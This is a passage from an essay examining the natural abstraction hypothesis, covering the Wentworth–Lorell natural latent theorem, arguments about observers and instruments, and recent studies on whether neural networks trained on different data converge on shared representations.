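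Wentworth's informal point about resources adds something the theorem lacks. If every pattern on the original board were equally likely to become the target, no early colouring would help, because each board would match the target on 18 squares on average. But an agent would still want to know where the cursor was and what flipping did, since it would need both for every target. Concepts of means may therefore depend less on goals than concepts of ends do. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly suggests that in the real world a few "levers" control most long-term conditions, so agents with very different long-term goals will want to control the same ones. Energy is a plausible example. The suggestion is an empirical claim about our environment, though, and it covers only agents with long-term goals.

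Evolutionary history sets the range of goals for animals, and training helps set it for an AI system. Soto asked Wentworth what would happen if a system in training acquired a goal about "molecular squiggles" and reshaped its concepts to fit that goal before researchers looked inside. Wentworth answered that he could probably understand such a concept once he paid attention to it. Claiming that a capable mind can learn a concept is weaker than claiming that different minds will arrive at the same concepts unprompted. *Abstractions are not Natural* raises the same objection using honeybees, whose dances tell other bees where to find nectar. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took years of study by researchers who cared about understanding bees.

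## How far different observers agree

Even if an observer's senses and goals both shape its variables, defenders of natural abstractions can still make the weaker claim that capable observers of the same world end up with nearly the same variables.

### Two cameras

*Abstractions are not Natural* tests this claim with two imagined systems that have the same goals and the same freedom to explore. One has a colour camera, and the other has a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. Suppose only the first develops a concept of blue. Most people wouldn't count this against the hypothesis, because the cameras explain the difference. The post's author expects defenders to also excuse differences in surroundings, in memory and computing power, and in goals. But if we excuse all these differences, the hypothesis covers only observers that are similar in all these respects. The author warns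 that this is close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems share abstractions if they are exactly alike.

The charge is fair against anyone who explains away each failure to converge after it happens. But a claim that holds only under certain conditions isn't necessarily trivial. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock agree only if both are working, yet it is still informative that they keep the same time. The natural abstraction hypothesis is more informative the more two observers can differ and still agree. Its defenders would have to state in advance how large that difference can be, and then measure it.

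### A discrete stock of abstractions

Wentworth answers that any environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent needs to be able to use nearly all of them, though it may pick some up only when it needs them. Two narrow agents can differ because they use different abstractions from the same set. Still, Wentworth doesn't expect to find agents using a continuum of abstractions. Some agents might track a spinning gear's speed, some its temperature and some both, but we shouldn't find a range of agents that each track a different mixture of the two.

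This claim answers the charge of triviality because observations could contradict it, but it has to leave room for conventions. People have measured length in cubits, yards and metres, but they share the concept of distance. Colour is a harder case, because wavelength varies continuously and languages put the border between blue and green in different places. A defender can say that wavelength is the natural variable and "blue" is a convention, like the metre, but then many everyday concepts may be conventions too.

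Wentworth also argues that a system without natural abstractions, such as one that simulated every particle, might need exponentially more computing power or data. This is a strong argument against using no abstractions at all. But like Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency, it doesn't rule out a different small set of coarse variables working as well as the familiar ones.

### Instruments and the tree genome

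Observers can also build instruments, so the senses they start with matter less. The owner of a black-and-white camera can photograph a scene through red, green and blue filters in turn and compare the three pictures, as early colour photographers did. In his conversation with Wentworth, Soto gave the example of people building a thermal camera to detect infrared light, which they can't see, and so extending their observable set S to a larger set S′. Agents that keep doing this might end up with much the same S′, whatever they began with. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it.

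An instrument has to respond to the new variable and produce a reading that its user can already distinguish, as a thermal camera does when it displays heat as visible colours. Ordinary forces make this possible for a great many quantities but not, as far as anyone knows, for a typical shuffled partition of a gas. Instruments should therefore help observers agree on those quantities, while typical shuffled partitions should remain undetectable to all of them. However, somebody must suspect that there is something to detect, and think it worth detecting, before building the instrument.

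Wentworth gives an example of how observers can suspect that a variable exists long before they can read its value. Trees of the same species resemble one another and can interbreed, so people could infer that something carried the information responsible. They later identified DNA as the carrier, and learned to read the sequence only much later. The typical genome of the species is roughly a natural latent over its members. If we know its sequence and some general background, we can learn almost nothing more about one tree by examining another. We can also estimate the sequence from any moderately large sample of the trees.

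Further observation can also correct a grouping that depends on a narrow S. The whitebark pine grows as a sprawling shrub on harsh mountainsides and as an upright tree in milder places, and some other species can also grow as shrubs. An observer who saw only the plants' outlines would group the shrubs together and separate them from the upright pines. One who also examined cones, needles and seedlings would need the species to explain what the shrubby and upright pines share.

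These examples help the defenders a good deal, but they concern what observers could find given enough time. One reader of the conversation objected that a realistic environment may contain a huge number of equally valid abstractions, many of them built on others. An agent with limited time will learn only the small fraction of these that serves its goals, and to understand another agent's concept it may first have to learn all the abstractions that concept is built on. Two agents could then be able to find the same S′ and still know very different parts of it.

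### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one observer's variables must be a function of another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment, and the theorem assumes that they already have three things in common:

- They divide the relevant observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂.
- They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
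- Each has a latent that accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent Λᴬ, and also given Bob's latent Λᴮ.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λᴬ, is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. The theorem shows that she has this guarantee if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent. Λᴬ already mediates between the parts, X₁ and X₂, so it only needs to be redundant as well, meaning that each part alone determines it.

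Redundancy is enough because it means that Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

Conversely, if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whichever latent Bob uses, it must satisfy the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is what the redundancy condition requires. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same information.

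The result tolerates small errors. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the experiment. The two majorities nearly always agree. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias leaves at most twice that, about 0.12 bits. An agent that explains the flips by the bias therefore has almost all the information that another agent keeps by recording the majority.

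### What the theorem assumes

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem they trace to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal structures. They show that, under their conditions, a natural latent in one model can still be recovered from the other. Because the theorem allows for these structural differences, it doesn't assume its own conclusion. The result is substantial, but it concerns agents that already observe the same things.

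The dispute with Soto, however, is in large part about the shared observations. Both cameras record brightness, so X₁ and X₂ could be the brightness of two parts of a scene. The theorem might then guarantee that the colour system's latent for the lighting is a function of the other system's latent. It can't guarantee anything about blue, which appears only in the colour system's observations.

Agents with the same total information can have different natural latents if they divide it differently among their sensors. Suppose three coins are tossed independently. One of Alice's sensors sees coins 1 and 2, and the other sees coins 1 and 3. One of Bob's sees coins 1 and 2, and the other sees coins 2 and 3. Both agents know the state of all three coins and make the same predictions about them. But Alice's natural latent is coin 1, which both of her sensors see, while Bob's is coin 2. Neither latent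 gives information about the other.

A defender could object that we should count each coin only once, at its own location. The coins would then share no information, and only a constant would be a natural latent for both Alice and Bob. This is a reasonable way to divide up the table, but the division comes from where things are located rather than from the theorem.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that observers will converge on the same latent. If X₁ is one chunk of a gas, Bob could use the chunk's entire microstate as his latent. The temperature is a function of that microstate, so the guarantee holds even if Bob never calculates the temperature or has any use for it. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons, but not theorems, for expecting agents to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, which suits a system that can pass on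 only a little information. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which suits a system that can't rely on any one input. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some distributions have no natural latent.

### Averaging over observers

Soto's idea is to call a variable natural if it is a good summary on average over all observers, which would avoid choosing one observer. But a simple average over everything that observers might care about gives every variable the same score as its shuffled copies.

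Suppose all the microstates of a system are equally likely. Score each partition P by adding up the information it gives about every partition Q:

N(P) = Σ I(P; Q), summed over all partitions Q.

A permutation σ of the microstates turns each partition P into a partition σP. Applying σ to both P and Q only renames the microstates, so I(σP; σQ) = I(P; Q). As Q runs through all the partitions, σQ does too, in a different order. The sums for N(P) and N(σP) therefore contain the same terms, so N(σP) = N(P).

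The score thus depends only on the sizes of the classes. In the toy gas of four molecules, the left-count is one of 12,612,600 partitions with the same class sizes, and all of them have the same score. Soto made this argument briefly when a reader suggested that natural partitions might be those useful for many others. He replied that this is false by combinatorics, since for any partition one can always construct just as many others that it affects. The sum also gives its highest score to the complete microstate, so it doesn't favour abstraction.

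An average can break the tie only if it treats a partition differently from its shuffled copies, and the dynamics provide a reason to do so. In the system of two noisy bits, a, b and their parity all score about 7.2 bits. If we instead add up how much information each carries about all fifteen partitions one step later, a and b score about 3.9 bits each and the parity only 2.3. This difference comes from the noise, so we don't have to judge which observers matter.

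We could also keep the original score but weight the partitions by which variables real forces and noise allow an observer to detect. The dynamics would then mostly determine which variables are natural, and the average would only count up the results. Where the dynamics leave a tie, as they do between a and b, the weights would have to reflect which observers exist. An average over life on Earth would be mostly an average over microbes, and building a billion new machines could change which variables are natural.

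### Networks that see and networks that read

Neither the theorem nor the average settles how far observers agree, so the question is partly empirical. The largest body of evidence comes from artificial neural networks, because researchers can give them different types of input, training data and goals and then look inside them. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. To compare an image network with a language network, researchers give the first a set of pictures and the second their captions, then check whether items with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

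In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whatever kind of data they learn from. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both, and counted how many were the same. More capable language models agreed better with vision models.

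Later work has narrowed this claim considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways large networks can appear more similar than they are. Wide networks use longer lists of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report only the best match among all pairs of layers, and deep networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the pictures and measuring how much similarity remained by chance.

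They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As language ability rose, the networks agreed more on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed that this agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, and counted the links that each pair of networks shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. When they also weighted shared links by how closely their lengths matched, with a mismatch of about 10 per cent reducing a link's weight to 37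 per cent, the average overlap fell to about a third of its former value. As they tightened the length requirement further, the advantage of larger models gradually disappeared.

Differences in distance need not worry a defender of natural abstractions much. The theorem guarantees only that two natural latents contain the same information, and a relabelling can preserve that information while stretching some distances and shrinking others. It could also change which points are neighbours, so agreement about neighbours goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

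The size of the test set is a more serious problem. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that a set of 1,024 items is too sparse to reveal fine distinctions, because two networks may choose the same neighbour for lack of a better one. In a larger set, the vision network might match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language network matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Both choices are sensible, and each reflects what that kind of data records best.

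When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million items, the share of neighbours that an image network and a language network had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of networks that used the same kind of data shared between 0.35 and 0.62 of their neighbours under the same test. Agreement between images and text held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the set, to one per cent of all the items, which makes it a test of broad categories. The study by You and colleagues used the original 1,024 items, so its result may also concern only broad categories.

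Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which might explain the gap, so Koepke and colleagues generated longer descriptions for a standard collection of photographs. Agreement improved as descriptions lengthened to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. The image and language networks reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision networks on a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, and 83 to 92 per cent on a measure dominated by the main directions of variation. Among recent language models, higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer brought the closer agreement with vision networks that the earlier trend predicted.

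These results support a modest version of the fallback. Networks that take different kinds of input form similar broad categories, but they arrange the details within those categories differently. This broad agreement might be enough for researchers to find "tree" or "person" inside an AI system, but it would help much less with a concept that depends on a fine distinction.

### Molecules and galaxies

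Scientific data give a better test in one respect, because physics describes what the different inputs have in common. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 networks that take different descriptions of matter as input, including molecules as text strings, atoms as 3D coordinates, and proteins as sequences or structures. Networks that use strings agreed with some that use coordinates more closely than language models usually agree with vision models. Among networks that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one.

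The match between strings and coordinates is less surprising than it sounds. The small molecules in that test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string listing the bonds contained most of the information in the coordinates. Training data affected the representations more than network design did. Two networks of very similar design produced sharply different representations when one was trained on small molecules and the other on materials.

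Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the networks on structures very unlike those in the training data, and nearly all of the networks collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information. Measures of overall geometry showed closer agreement on these structures than on familiar ones. A high similarity score is therefore evidence for a natural abstraction only if the representations also carry information about the thing they represent.

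Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with galaxies in *The Platonic Universe*. They gave eleven families of networks observations of the same galaxies from different instruments, including ground-based optical telescopes, the infrared James Webb Space Telescope and a spectrograph, which splits light into its wavelengths. They also measured how well a simple formula could recover each galaxy's mass, redshift and rate of star formation from the networks' representations of the telescope images. The better networks encoded these quantities, the more they agreed about which galaxies lay close together in their representations, though not about the overall geometry. This held even between images and spectra, which share almost no surface features.

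That is good evidence that agreement can reflect the physics of the object. But the networks differed less than the telescopes did. Most of the networks had learned from everyday pictures, and the researchers converted the images from every telescope to the same angular size and three colour channels before giving them to the networks.

### Different goals in one world

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the goals instead. The world consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Small networks are given numbered names for the cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, but never the coordinates. The seven kinds of question include how far apart two cities are, what angle three of them form, and whether two lines between cities cross.

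Networks trained on only one kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Questions about distance produced thread-like shapes, while questions about angles produced a surface. Networks trained on two or three kinds agreed much more, even when they had no kind of question in common. Their similarity levelled off at about 0.85 out of 1 in the later layers. The networks trained on one kind answered those questions accurately, except for those trained on crossing lines, which failed to learn, so poor performance doesn't explain why the others disagreed.

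This supports Wentworth's view that agents with broader abilities share more abstractions. It also answers part of the triviality charge, since networks with entirely different tasks still converged. But every task depended on the same two coordinates, which Park chose. Networks trained on questions about a map with the cities shuffled would presumably have arranged the cities to fit that map, however many kinds of question they learned. The experiment shows how varied goals can reveal a structure they all depend on, but not that the goals of real agents depend on a common structure.

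### Separating the world from the channel

Almost all of this evidence is open to the objection that the networks learned from data people had already organised, so they might agree because of those human choices rather than because they learned about the same world. Photographers choose what to photograph, and writers choose which features to mention. Koepke and colleagues say that the broad agreement between images and text is "expected from overlapping internet data". Scientific data come with fewer captions, but scientists still choose the instruments, the samples and the format.

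To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the world and the channel independently. Park comes closest, by changing the questions on a fixed map, but doesn't test the same questions on a rearranged map. A fuller experiment could use two simulated worlds with the same microstates. In the first, noise would act independently on each of many bits. The second would apply the same laws to a shuffled version of the microstates, so that different variables became predictable. A program would randomly generate two sets of sensors for each world, to keep human categories out of their design.

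Separate networks for each of the four combinations of world and sensors would then learn from scratch to predict their own sensor readings. After training, researchers would show every network the same large set of microstates through its own sensors and compare which microstates each network places close together. If networks with the same laws but different sensors matched closely, while networks with the same sensors but different laws did not, the agreement would come from the world. The opposite result would suggest that it came from the sensors. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how much agreement came from the sensors and the networks' design alone.

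The experimenters would still have to choose the range of sensors the program could draw from. If each sensor read only a few neighbouring bits, results from the first world would favour the defenders, because its predictable variables would be easy to detect. In the second world, the same sensors would mostly miss the predictable variables, and networks could agree while predicting very little. If sensors could instead read any function of the microstate, each world would have observers suited to it, as Soto's argument requires. Running the experiment with several ranges would show how far agreement depends on that choice.
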